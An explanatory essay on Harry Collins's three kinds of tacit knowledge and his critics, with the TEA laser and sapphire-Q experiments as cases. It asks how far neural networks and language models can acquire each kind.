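# Harry Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge and what machines can learn of them

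## What does Collins mean by tacit knowledge, and what are its three kinds?

Tacit knowledge is what someone knows how to do but has not put, or cannot put, into words or any other explicit form. For example, a cyclist can keep a bicycle upright without being able to explain how, and a native speaker can hear that a remark is rude but may struggle to say which part gave offence. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term in the mid-twentieth century, and writers on science, management, medicine and artificial intelligence have since used it in ways that are not always consistent.

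Harry Collins, a British sociologist who studies how scientists learn from one another, argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people leave unsaid for ordinary social reasons. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot exercise by following a description, because of how human bodies and brains work. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by taking part in its life. The division matters for machines because whatever stops a person from explaining a skill may not stop engineers from building a machine that does the same job.

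### Polanyi's remark

Polanyi began his book *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognize the face of someone we know among a million others, but usually cannot tell how we do it. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks what "cannot" means here. The remark may mean that we cannot tell everything we know at any one time, though all of it could eventually be told. Or it may mean that nobody could ever tell some of what we know. Polanyi granted that it was hard to say exactly what the fact meant, and his example fits both readings.

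The choice determines whether a manual for a trade could ever be complete. If the experts have merely not told us what they know yet, patient questioning will get it out of them and into the manual, but if they could never tell us, the manual will always leave something out, however long it grows.

Collins's first published paper, in 1974, described how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser. He had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge, as he recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his 2011 reply to two reviewers of the book. Polanyi had written about personal knowledge, the individual's act of knowing, whereas Collins was interested in groups and treats knowledge as a kind of stuff that passes between people. He also counts an ability as knowledge, so if he can ride a bike, he knows how to ride a bike, whether or not he knows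 how he does it.

### Why the explicit comes first

Collins summarizes the plan of his book as "explain 'explicit', then classify tacit". He had expected to write a first draft in about four weeks, but it took him two years. He says that things only began to clear when he saw that he could not say what tacit knowledge was without first saying what it was opposed to. As far as he could find, nobody had written a book on explicit knowledge. So the first three main chapters cover explicit knowledge, and the next three each cover one kind of tacit knowledge.

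Collins treats explicit knowledge, the kind that gets told, as the strange case that needs explaining, whereas people tend to see tacit knowledge that way. He points out that for nearly all of the universe's history nobody told anybody anything, and that trees grew and animals hunted without any telling.

Collins begins his account of telling with "strings", his term for bits of stuff with patterns on them, such as ink on paper or sound waves in air. A string has no meaning of its own. The marks in a cycling manual, for example, convey something only to a reader who can interpret them. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that strings can, to some extent, transfer in the right circumstances. Collins gives "explicable" four senses, which go well beyond writing things down and include building a machine that does the task and explaining it scientifically. Somebody may therefore make a skill explicit,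 in his sense, even if nobody who has the skill could describe it.

The physician Stephen Henry and the philosopher Charles Lowney, both followers of Polanyi, reviewed the book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011). Lowney observed that if "tacit" properly means what cannot become explicit, then only collective knowledge is tacit, because Collins thinks relational and somatic knowledge can become explicit. For Collins, knowledge that could be spelled out tomorrow is still tacit today, because for now a learner has to get it from someone who has it. That seems a reasonable reply as long as one distinguishes what is tacit so far from what is tacit for good, which is the purpose of the three kinds.

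### Three things a cyclist may not say

Suppose a woman lends her bicycle to a friend. The front brake grabs in the wet, so on rainy days she slows with the rear brake first. She does not mention this, and the friend finds out only when the front brake grabs at the bottom of a hill.

The tip about the brake is relational tacit knowledge. It is tacit, as Collins puts it, "for no deep reason". The owner may be keeping it secret, but more likely it does not occur to her that her friend needs telling. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences", meaning that different things stand out to the person who knows and the person who does not. She may not even have noticed that she brakes this way. Henry gives a medical example of inattention, in which a doctor who is running late does not notice that his patient is annoyed. He could have noticed, or she could have told him. In each case, a question or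 some attention would bring the knowledge out, at least a piece at a time.

Critics have attacked the relational category more than the other two. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, calls it an interloper. He argues that if I know something and do not tell you, the knowledge is explicit for me and you are simply ignorant, so neither of us has tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that secrets are tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships, and *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) proposes another name for the category. Taber's objection surely holds for the owner who could have recited the tip and forgot to, but less obviously for the owner who has never noticed her own habit. Collins also keeps the category for a practical reason. All three kinds feel alike to the learner, who finds that the instructions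 do not work and that the remedy is to spend time with somebody who can do the thing. Much of what looks mysterious in a craft may therefore be knowledge that somebody could have stated but didn't. Collins says that his own earlier writings confused the three kinds, and that he could distinguish them only after separating out the relational kind.

Suppose the friend has never ridden before. However long the owner spends explaining, the friend will still fall off, because balance is somatic tacit knowledge. Taber compares it to walking, which he knows how to do although he could not list the muscle contractions in order. We cannot perceive everything our bodies are doing, and we could not act on a full description fast enough if we had one. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, which no rider can use but a quick enough robot might. Collins is firm that such limits are facts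 about us. Skilled typists slow down when they attend to the keys, which he takes as a fact about people rather than about typing.

Henry imagines a patient whose rash comes and goes with small changes in her body temperature and blood antibodies. She cannot say when it began or how it has changed, because she cannot feel antibodies and her memory is fallible. Although she cannot get this knowledge herself, an instrument could record both quantities, and an equation might then predict the rash.

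To ride in traffic, the friend needs more than balance. The friend has to judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way or looking for a house number, how much room a car will leave, and whether slipping to the front of the queue at a red light is normal or an insult. The rules of the road cover only some of this, and the rest depends on local habit. In *Tacit knowledge* (2010), a *New Scientist* article quoted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (2010), Collins says that Polanyi missed this half of cycling. The unspoken conventions of traffic are collective tacit knowledge. They vary hugely between places and times, and nobody can describe them from moment to moment.

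Collins distinguishes collective tacit knowledge from the other two kinds by who owns it. A cyclist's sense of balance is the cyclist's own, whereas the conventions of a city's traffic belong to the people who use its streets, and a newcomer can only borrow them. His main example is language. No individual decides what counts as good English, which changes as its speakers use it differently, and someone who stopped listening to them would slowly fall out of date. People come to share such knowledge through socialisation, living or talking among the members of a group until they judge things more or less as the group does. Collins does not claim to know how this works in detail.

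### Ingredients of a skill

The three kinds usually occur together in the same activity, as they do in cycling, so they are not categories for sorting occupations. Lowney offered the master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge and bike riding as an example of somatic knowledge, which Collins called "quite wrong". Collins says a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but somebody must still judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal before it is unacceptable, and that judgement draws on collective knowledge. A martial artist has trained reflexes, but also knows, from belonging to a community with standards, that hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat would not count as a proper win.

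Different parts of surgery involve different kinds of tacit knowledge, so surgery as a whole can't be assigned to one kind. The same is true of any job that a machine might do. For example, a machine may be able to balance a bicycle but be unable to ride it in traffic.

Henry applied Collins's scheme to routine visits to the doctor. He and his colleagues filmed the visits, then showed the recordings to the doctors and patients and asked what they had been thinking. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had failed to notice at the time. A few doctors mentioned adjusting their tone of voice, which patients rarely remarked on. Henry suggests that this may be somatic, since a patient who is talking and remembering symptoms has little attention to spare. One patient was pleased that her new doctor was much kinder than the last, and knowing what counts as kindness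 in a doctor is collective knowledge. The study shows all three kinds in one ordinary setting, but it doesn't test the scheme, because Henry had mostly finished it before he read Collins and only then sorted the comments into the three kinds.

The bodily and social parts of a skill may be hard to separate. Lowney asks whether the body or the culture determines the right next chord in improvised jazz. He also describes a fighter whose body responds to an unfamiliar blow in a new and fitting way. Collins's baseball bat example shows that a community decides what counts as a fair win, but it doesn't explain where the fighter's improvised parry came from. Henry reports that Collins himself regards the boundaries as neither always clear nor fixed, and improvised jazz seems to be a case where they are unclear.

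### How far each kind resists

Collins ranks the kinds as weak (relational), medium (somatic) and strong (collective) by how hard each is to make explicit, not by how important it is or how long it takes to learn. Learning to balance may take a child weeks, and picking up a fact about a brake takes a second, but Collins groups the two together because both are explicable in principle. His main division separates them from collective tacit knowledge, which cannot be explicated "as far as we can foresee".

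Collins's careful qualification means that we will not reach a scientific explanation of social life by small steps from what we know now. He allows that some genius may produce one tomorrow. Meanwhile, he treats the social much as Newton treated gravity, as something nobody can see or touch but whose effects are plain enough for it to explain other things. In the book he calls his division a "hostage to fortune", a claim that events could falsify. Readers have sometimes attributed a stronger claim to him. Henry, for example, credits him with arguing convincingly that collective tacit knowledge "can never be made wholly explicit", even with massive supercomputers or armies of researchers.

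Taber doubts even the cautious version. He suggests that if people can detect the cues that show what is appropriate in a given setting, then arguably somebody could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins resists this because he thinks the knowledge is located in society and the individual only draws on it. This explains well why no single cyclist could write out the conventions of the road, but it is a weaker reason to think that nobody could extract them by studying a very large number of cyclists.

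### Salutes and greetings

Besides the three kinds of tacit knowledge, Collins distinguishes two kinds of action, mimeomorphic and polimorphic. He introduced the distinction with the philosopher Martin Kusch in 1998, and Collins and Thorne (2026) still use it in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. In a mimeomorphic action, repeating the relevant physical movement reproduces the action, as in their example of a salute. In a polimorphic action, the movements have to change with the social situation, as in their example of a greeting. Someone who greeted a bank manager, a toddler and a widow at a funeral with the same slap on the back would repeat one movement but perform three different actions. Other people might take the repeated movement as a joke, or as hostile, mad or foreign.

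Turning a bicycle's pedals is mimeomorphic. Thanking a driver who has given way is polimorphic, because a raised hand will work in one place and puzzle people in another. Collins thinks a machine can reproduce a mimeomorphic action because the action has a fixed pattern of movement. People may still need a coach beside them to learn one, but he takes that to be a fact about human learners. A polimorphic action has no fixed pattern, and performing it properly draws on collective tacit knowledge. One piece of behaviour can involve both. The arm movement of a salute is the same every time, but knowing whom to salute, and when a salute would be insolent, takes some acquaintance with the army.

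### Learning without written rules

For a long time, programmers gave computers their abilities by writing rules, so tacit knowledge seemed beyond machines because nobody could write it down. Neural networks can gain abilities that nobody has written down as rules. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. In the simplest form of training, a program gives the network an example, such as a photograph, compares the network's answer with the correct one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many such corrections, the network does well on photographs that were not used in training. Nobody has given it a rule for telling cats from dogs, and its builders generally cannot work one out from the numbers afterwards. A language model begins training in the same way, with text as the examples and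 the next word as the correct answer, and then goes through further training.

In 2011 Henry thought it probably impossible to build a machine that could reliably identify a rash that changed in shape, colour and place on the body, because the machine would lack collective tacit knowledge. Networks trained on labelled images now routinely recognise things that vary in these ways. Henry's other point about rashes holds up better. Cultures differ in how troublesome a rash must be before someone takes it to a doctor, and a photograph does not show this.

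Collins's 2010 book already covers neural networks, listing them with cats, dogs and paint sprayers as more complex mechanisms. Lowney reports that Collins sees them as learning mechanically, much as an animal is conditioned by reward and punishment. Sixteen years later, Collins and Thorne write that such networks come much closer than earlier AI to embedding themselves in human societies. They credit the success of language models to this embedding but consider it incomplete. The fact that nobody can write the rules for collective tacit knowledge is therefore no longer enough reason to say that a machine cannot acquire it.

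## What would it mean for a machine to have tacit knowledge?

Asking whether a machine has tacit knowledge can mean asking whether it can perform a task, whether anyone can explain how to do the task, or whether the machine knows how to do it as a person does. The answers to these three questions can differ for the same machine.

Collins uses typing as an example, which Thornton takes up in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. Collins imagines a machine that scans clearly printed text, converts it into editable text and types it out again as fast as any human. Its engineers can explain each step, but few people would say that the machine knows how to type. A skilled typist knows how to type, but may be unable to say where the letter B is without moving a finger. A beginner who hunts for each key types badly, but can say exactly what she is doing.

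### Four ways to make a skill explicit

Lowney, in his Polanyi Society review, sets out the four senses that Collins gives to "explicable". Three of them are elaboration, transformation and mechanisation. Elaboration means saying more, as when a master answers an apprentice's question and fills a gap in the instructions. Transformation means changing one pattern into another that people can read, as when a clerk turns a coded message into plain English. Mechanisation means building a machine that does what people do, such as a robot that rides a bicycle.

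The last sense is explanation, a scientific account of the causes at work. Polanyi's formula for cycling is an example. A rider who starts to tip over at an angle α must steer into a curve on the side of the lean, whose radius r should be proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle, or r ∼ v²/α. At twice the speed, the same lean requires a curve with four times the radius.

Collins says he put his list of four senses together "with a lot of sweat and a pick and shovel", and that he would have been happier with a theory that made it obvious why there are four rather than three or five.

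Mechanisation differs from the others because owning a robot that can cycle doesn't teach anyone to cycle. Collins includes it because of what he means by "strings", the patterned bits of stuff that carry explicit knowledge. He defines them so broadly that almost every physical object is a string, including a robot and a cyclist's body. He also regards changing one string into another as basically ordinary cause and effect. An engineer who builds a robot cyclist has therefore turned a pattern in flesh into a pattern in metal, much as the clerk turned code into English. Lowney compares the working machine to a proof in formal logic, in which each line follows from earlier ones by rules that anyone could apply without understanding them. If the robot stays upright, balancing must break down into steps of that sort.

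A rock that cracks in the frost also changes from one pattern to another, but nobody would say that the frost had made anything explicit. In his reply to Lowney, Collins adds a condition that he had neglected to put in the book. He says that building a machine makes something explicit because nobody would build one unless they could "use/interpret" it.

### Thornton's objection

Thornton's objection starts from this third sense. If building a machine makes a skill explicit, a skill becomes less tacit when engineers mechanise it. Collins accepts this, and concludes that because a robot might ride by Polanyi's formula, this aspect of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Suppose engineers build a typing robot. A skilled typist in another city finds the keys as she did before, can say no more about how she does it, and may never hear of the robot. Her knowledge hasn't changed, yet on Collins's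 account it has become less tacit. Thornton calls this "action at a distance" and thinks it shows that Collins has changed the subject. The engineers have made the task explicit, but Collins's scheme does not describe the typist's way of knowing how to do it.

Thornton finds the same slide in Collins's early work on lasers. Laboratories that copied a working laser also copied its short top lead, a wire whose length turned out to matter, without knowing why it worked. Collins offers this as a case of people not knowing what they know. Thornton replies that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. It stayed short because the laboratories copied the laser, and no scientist was paying attention to its length.

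Thornton suspects that the trouble began with strings, or bare physical patterns. Collins had long been impressed by Wittgenstein's point that a rule cannot contain all the rules for its own use. Someone who hears "2, 4, 6, 8" and has to continue in the same way may say "10, 12, 14, 16", but at a football match the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" Collins concluded that the marks have no meaning in themselves, so he defined the explicit in terms of strings. Thornton agrees that people need not all read a mark the same way, but he points out that regular drivers have no doubt about what a stop sign means. He would instead contrast the tacit with what a community can put into words. If every case of cause and effect can count as making something explicit, he says, it is hard to see what is left to be tacit.

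*Collins’s Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* partly solves this problem by recommending that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit say for whom and when, and that anyone who calls it explicit also say in which of the four senses. With those labels, the action at a distance disappears, because typing can be explicit for the robot's engineers, in the sense of mechanisation, while remaining tacit for the typist, in the sense of elaboration. Collins could accept this and lose very little. But Thornton's main point still holds, because a skill can be explicit in three of the four senses without that showing anything about the person who has it. Collins's scheme is therefore useful for judging what engineers might build, but much less useful for judging what, if anything, the finished machine would know.

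### Who counts as a knower

Collins counts an ability as knowledge. He thinks philosophers have puzzled over whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge only because they began with a definition suited to explicit knowledge. He nevertheless denies that machines or animals know anything, however well they perform a task. Cats hunt small animals better than people do, and sieves generally sort stones better, but in his view neither has any knowledge, tacit or explicit.

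Collins's reason is that animals and machines do not share our social and intentional life. He says self-consciousness is irrelevant.

Two of Collins's positions are hard to reconcile. He warns against studying knowledge through human experience, which depends on the accident of what our bodies are like. Cycling, for instance, would be a different skill on the Moon. But he also holds that humans are the only knowers. In his reply to Lowney, he admits that something here is "not quite squared-away". He instinctively believes he is right, but does not think he has found the way to say it.

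Collins allows that evidence could change the verdict on machines. According to Lowney, he takes his test from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. A machine could properly be said to use tacit knowledge if it responded fluently in language, with a skill beyond what a look-up table or mechanical procedure could provide. In 2011 these two requirements seemed to go together, since nobody had a mechanical procedure that produced fluent conversation. Language models now converse fluently, and they do it by arithmetic on a computer. They pass or come close if only fluency matters, but no ordinary computer could ever pass if the skill must not come from a mechanical procedure. Collins, writing with Thorne in 2026, declines to say whether such models understand.

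### Interpretation and attention

Lowney's main complaint is that Collins applies his own principle selectively. Collins says that unrecognised mechanical processes are not tacit knowledge but just "the way the world unfolds". By the same reasoning, Lowney argues, a mechanical process that someone has copied in a machine is not explicit knowledge until somebody interprets it. He also thinks that Collins's examples help make craft look mechanical, because a sieve has no purposes and copy typing is by definition the turning of one pattern into another. A master craftsman makes small judgements throughout a job and adapts to material that behaves unexpectedly, and a list of steps written afterwards leaves that out.

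Polanyi's own account, as Lowney presents it, avoids the problem of the distant robot. For Polanyi, knowledge is tacit when a person relies on it while attending to something else. The typist relies on her feel for the keys while attending to the words. Even if she read a complete written description of the keys, her knowledge of them would be tacit once she went back to typing.

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger drew a similar contrast between a hammer in use, which the carpenter hardly notices, and the same hammer as an object to inspect. Trubody (2013), in *When Tacit is Not Tacit Enough*, uses Heidegger to argue that Collins framed the problem badly and that his use of strings is a sign of this. Trubody suggests that what Collins calls tacit is either not truly tacit or not tacit enough. The first charge is partly fair for relational and somatic knowledge, since Collins thinks people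 could in principle make both explicit.

Polanyi and Heidegger describe the skilled person better than Collins does, but their accounts are harder to apply to machines. Both depend on what a person attends to, and it is unclear how anyone could check what a machine attends to in that sense, or whether it attends to anything.

### Machines that nobody can explain

When Collins wrote his book, engineers who mechanised a task could usually explain how it was done. An engineer who wanted a robot to balance a bicycle would start from something like Polanyi's formula, so a working robot was good evidence that somebody understood balancing. A neural network can be trained without such a formula, so it may perform a task that nobody has explained.

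Collins's phrase "use/interpret" now covers two different things, because people can use a trained network without being able to interpret its workings. If use is enough, a network that performs a skill makes the skill explicit, even though no one can describe or teach it any better than before. Collins would probably have to accept this, because he regards a thing as meaningful when people can interpret it "in a usable way". But then a network that matched people's social judgements would make even collective tacit knowledge explicit, without the scientific explanation of social life that Collins thought might take a genius. If he also required an explanation, the skill would stay tacit, but a machine would still have it. In either case, we can no longer infer from the fact that knowledge is tacit whether a machine can do what the knower does.

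Collins defines explicit knowledge as knowledge that strings can transfer in the right circumstances, and this definition runs into a similar difficulty. The file that holds a network's numbers is a string. An engineer can transfer the whole ability by copying the file to another suitable computer, but a person who read the whole file would learn nothing about the task. The ability is therefore explicit between machines and tacit for us, so we should specify for whom knowledge is tacit.

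A network that can take a person's place may not work the way the person does. Turner's introduction to *Understanding the Tacit* (2014) attributes to Collins the view that machines can do the things somatic knowledge involves, but will do them in a different way. Finding out what a network has learned requires looking inside it.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding proposes a way to describe the tacit knowledge a language model might have. She starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's idea that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules they cannot state. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that a speaker's behaviour may fit a rule without the rule guiding it, and that different sets of rules may fit the same behaviour equally well. Budding adopts the philosopher Martin Davies's answer that tacit knowledge of a rule is a structure inside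 the speaker that causes and explains the behaviour.

Suppose two networks both give the correct past tense of a thousand regular English verbs. One has stored a thousand separate pairs, such as "walk" and "walked". The other has a single internal structure that adds the ending to every verb. Damage to that structure would spoil all the second network's answers at once, while damage to one of the first network's stored pairs would spoil only one answer. On an account like Davies's, only the second network has tacit knowledge of the rule.

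Budding's proposal gives researchers a structure to look for inside the network, and it rules out inferring a rule from good answers alone. It does not settle whether a network knows anything in a fuller sense, a question that *What Do Large Language Models Know?* deliberately sets aside. Davies also uses "tacit knowledge" somewhat differently from Collins. Davies means rules inside one speaker or one network, while Collins's collective kind belongs to a society. Collins would presumably call the structure inside the network a mechanism. Finding such a structure would also partly explain the skill, so what Davies calls the network's tacit knowledge would be closer to being explicit in Collins's sense.

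### Which standard to use

Whether a machine could gain power over people depends on how well it performs. A letter that persuades a bank manager to release money has the same effect whether or not its writer knows anything about bank managers. Explanation matters to people who want to predict or correct the machine, but the machine can use a skill that no one has explained.

A harder question is whether a machine could belong to a group as a native speaker belongs to a language. One good performance would not answer it. Collins refuses to call machines knowers because they do not share our social life, and the testable part of this is shared judgement. The machine would have to agree with the group's members about what is rude, funny or a good argument, including in cases nobody had prepared it for, and keep agreeing as the group's views changed.

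## Can a machine learn what experts leave unsaid?

Relational tacit knowledge should be the easiest of the three kinds for a machine to learn, because experts could put it into words and a machine could in principle be given those words as text. In practice, the text often does not exist. Collins first met this problem among physicists trying to build a laser.

### The laser builders

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. Above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure, an electric discharge usually collapses into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning, instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending electrical pulses too short for an arc to build up across the laser's axis rather than along it. In 1970, after two years of official secrecy, the laboratory announced the Transversely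 Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. The machine was fairly small and inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built a simple version of the laser could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found two government and five university laboratories in Britain that had built the laser or were building it. He interviewed members of all seven, and later people at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because nobody could argue about whether one worked. A working laser's beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, he recalled in *Physics Today*'s *Q&A* (2021).

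Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried and there was by then a considerable literature. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A language model trained on every paper about a technique is in much the same position as that go-between.

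Collins was careful about how much this proved. He chose the laser because it was new and made of visible parts, which suited his thesis unusually well, and he allowed that someone might reinvent it without reading anything. In fact, a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. He showed that the papers did not contain enough for their readers to build the laser, but not that nobody could have worked out the rest by experimenting.

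One of the missing items was the length of a wire, the top lead, which ran from a large capacitor to the upper electrode. Collins explained to *Physics Today* that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. People who had visited a working laser built an elaborate metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they are. The distance matters because a longer wire has more inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current. A long lead therefore spoils the brief pulse that the laser needs, though the first people to copy a short lead knew none of this.

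Being told about the lead did not always help either. Collins worked alongside one builder, Bob Harrison, who knew that the top leads had to be "short". Harrison made them short by his own standards, and the laser failed. According to Collins's 2010 book, Harrison eventually found that to make the leads short enough for a TEA laser, he had to mount the capacitors upside down in a strong steel frame. Later, when people understood the laser better as a piece of electronics, they specified a length of eight inches (20 cm) or less. A machine could have learned that limit from later accounts of the laser, but the word "short" alone would have helped it no more than it helped Harrison.

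### Why experts leave things unsaid

Collins later classed much of what the laser builders had to learn as relational. His 2010 book gives five reasons why such knowledge stays unsaid, and he admits that they make the category a "ragbag."

Secrecy is the most obvious reason experts leave things unsaid. The laser laboratories Collins studied rarely refused visitors, but some showed only part of the apparatus, and others answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist told Collins that he gave "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and get ahead. Masters of a craft may also keep secrets from their own apprentices. Collins quotes an account of Japanese potters, whose apprentices are expected to steal the master's secrets by watching. Lynch adds that people can use unsaid knowledge strategically in labour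 conflicts and to defend a profession's autonomy, so some experts would have good reason to keep it from a machine in particular.

Reading doesn't reveal what experts keep secret, and asking works badly when the visitor doesn't know which question would matter. A machine can ask far more questions than a polite visitor can, but it can't make anyone answer them. Watching is more promising, because scientists who are using a trick can't easily hide it from someone in the laboratory. Collins suspected that etiquette allowed visitors to remember what they saw but not to photograph it. It is hard to see how that etiquette would apply to a machine whose memory is a recording. Secrecy probably protects an expert from a machine about as well as from a human rival, and how well depends mostly on who gets into the laboratory.

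Some knowledge stays unsaid because pointing to an object is much easier than describing it. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge. Everything is there to see, but a full description would be too complicated for anyone to speak or take in. This is largely a limit on human speakers and listeners. A machine can take in a description thousands of pages long, or a few hundred photographs from different angles. Collins notes that a learner may also need to touch the object, ask someone to adjust it, or have it taken apart to see inside. A machine with a camera and a cooperative technician could do most of that, though more slowly than a person handling the object directly.

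Other knowledge is too much trouble to list. Collins imagines an old warehouseman who could not write down where everything is, but who will walk straight to the right shelf if you show him a broken part. The firm could number the racks, compile a catalogue and replace him with a computer. Whether it does depends on the cost and on how much it trusts him to stay. Machines have their clearest advantage here because they can easily store and search long lists, though a person or machine must first go round the shelves and record what is there.

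Mismatched saliences are harder to deal with. An expert who wants to tell a learner everything can't, because there is no end to what might be relevant. He has to guess what the learner doesn't know, and he can guess wrong. This happened to the laser builders with the shape of certain electrodes. The laboratory that supplied the design gave out the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile another British laboratory had filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that perhaps six months and £2,000 were lost through not knowing this.

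A machine could avoid much of this problem by asking questions, as long as it also asked about things that seemed settled, such as how accurate the curve had to be. It could also describe its failed attempt and let the expert notice what was wrong, as people do when they call a colleague for help. But experts guess what a learner lacks from their experience with human learners. A language model may know the equations better than the expert but lack something any student learns in the first week at the bench, and the expert may not think to mention it.

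The last reason is that the expert does not know that the thing matters, as was true of those who copied the short lead. A learner cannot find it out by asking, because the expert has no answer to give, or by reading, because nobody wrote it down. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* disputes whether this counts as knowledge at all, but a learner whose lead is too long has the same problem either way.

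Collins thinks people pick up what experts leave unsaid by staying close to someone competent and imitating them as a matter of course. This does not always work. One British group built what was, as far as they could tell, an exact copy of a successful laser, but gave up when it failed. A member of the original Canadian laboratory saw that a laser elsewhere depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his earlier experience.

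A machine might do better than either by comparing many cases. Given the dimensions of fifty lasers and a note of which ones worked, even a simple statistical program would probably pick out the length of the top lead, without any theory of inductance. A machine could also find the answer by changing one thing at a time. But people record what they think matters, and nobody thought the lead mattered, so the records would probably leave out its length. A machine that learns only from records will therefore tend to miss what the experts missed, but one with its own cameras and measuring instruments could avoid this problem.

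### Pork fat and patience

Thirty years later, Collins found the same difficulties in a harder experiment when he followed Western physicists' attempts to repeat a Russian measurement (*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, 2001). The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors because such mirrors add less noise to the signal. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland had tried to match this, but none had come close before the summer of 1999.

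The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. In a good crystal, the vibration takes about twenty minutes to fade. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp that holds it, or any air left in the chamber, and every leak makes the crystal appear worse than it is, so most mistakes give a low reading. A physicist with a low reading can't tell whether the sapphire is poor, the technique is poor, or the Russians were wrong.

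In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group worked on it for three weeks with twenty different suspensions. He then told them that he had looked in the notebooks and the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had seen how carefully he worked and his adjustments had improved things when he said they would. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after another week they got a high reading.

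The Moscow team had already published some of what the Glasgow group needed. In a book, they had described the importance of a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and had included a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension. But a reader could easily take the drawing for a rough diagram, and the right amount of pork fat can't be put into words. The Glasgow group had been using a laboratory grease and steel piano wire. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk, which he greased either with a thicker thread rubbed with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The group adopted the ear method but found that some people's skin was too dry for it, so they began recording in their notebooks whose grease was on the thread.

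They also learned patience from Checkhov. If they got several similar readings in a morning, they used to accept them as the true value, whereas he would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed a result. He saved time elsewhere, for example by pumping the chamber for only half as long on trial runs.

A language model that had read the Moscow team's book might well have suggested pork fat and a shorter thread, since both were there for anyone who took them seriously, but it could not have learned from the book how much fat to use. An automated apparatus could try a hundred different amounts and measure each one without tiring as a physicist would, but it would need a reason to continue the search. Collins argues that trust gave the Glasgow group that reason, and he suggests an easy substitute: scientists could report how hard the experiment was. In his invented example, the first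 success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and a new sample now takes about seven. A machine could use such figures at least as well as a person could, but conventions of scientific writing discourage reporting them because it looks like weakness.

Some groups succeeded without visits. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, with tungsten wire in place of silk, and an American group had measured high values in glass by an entirely different method. Contact with an expert saves a great deal of trial and error, but a group that does enough of it can sometimes succeed without that contact.

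### Why the supply does not run out

Collins thinks that any one piece of relational knowledge can be made explicit, but not all of it at once. Secrets are about as likely to disappear as crime. People can know what is in everyone else's head only in a very small group, such as a married couple or a platoon. Recognising everything that now goes unrecognised would mean completing science, since things nobody has noticed, just beyond its frontier, will always affect experiments.

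Some years after the first vague articles on the laser, a paper appeared with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first telephoned the people who had written it to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and after the call changed the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. Meanwhile, two Canadian firms were selling the laser ready-made, and someone who buys one doesn't need to know anything about leads. By then the people working on improved versions had new difficulties. One of them told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked.

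In their 2026 paper on language models, Collins and Thorne also say that as a science develops, some of its tacit knowledge gets written down, but never all of it. At the frontier, experts share a good deal in conversation that never reaches print. On this view, a machine that learns from text will be good at settled science but late to learn everything else. Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on procedures that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. They see no reason why machines couldn't contribute at the frontier of these sciences.

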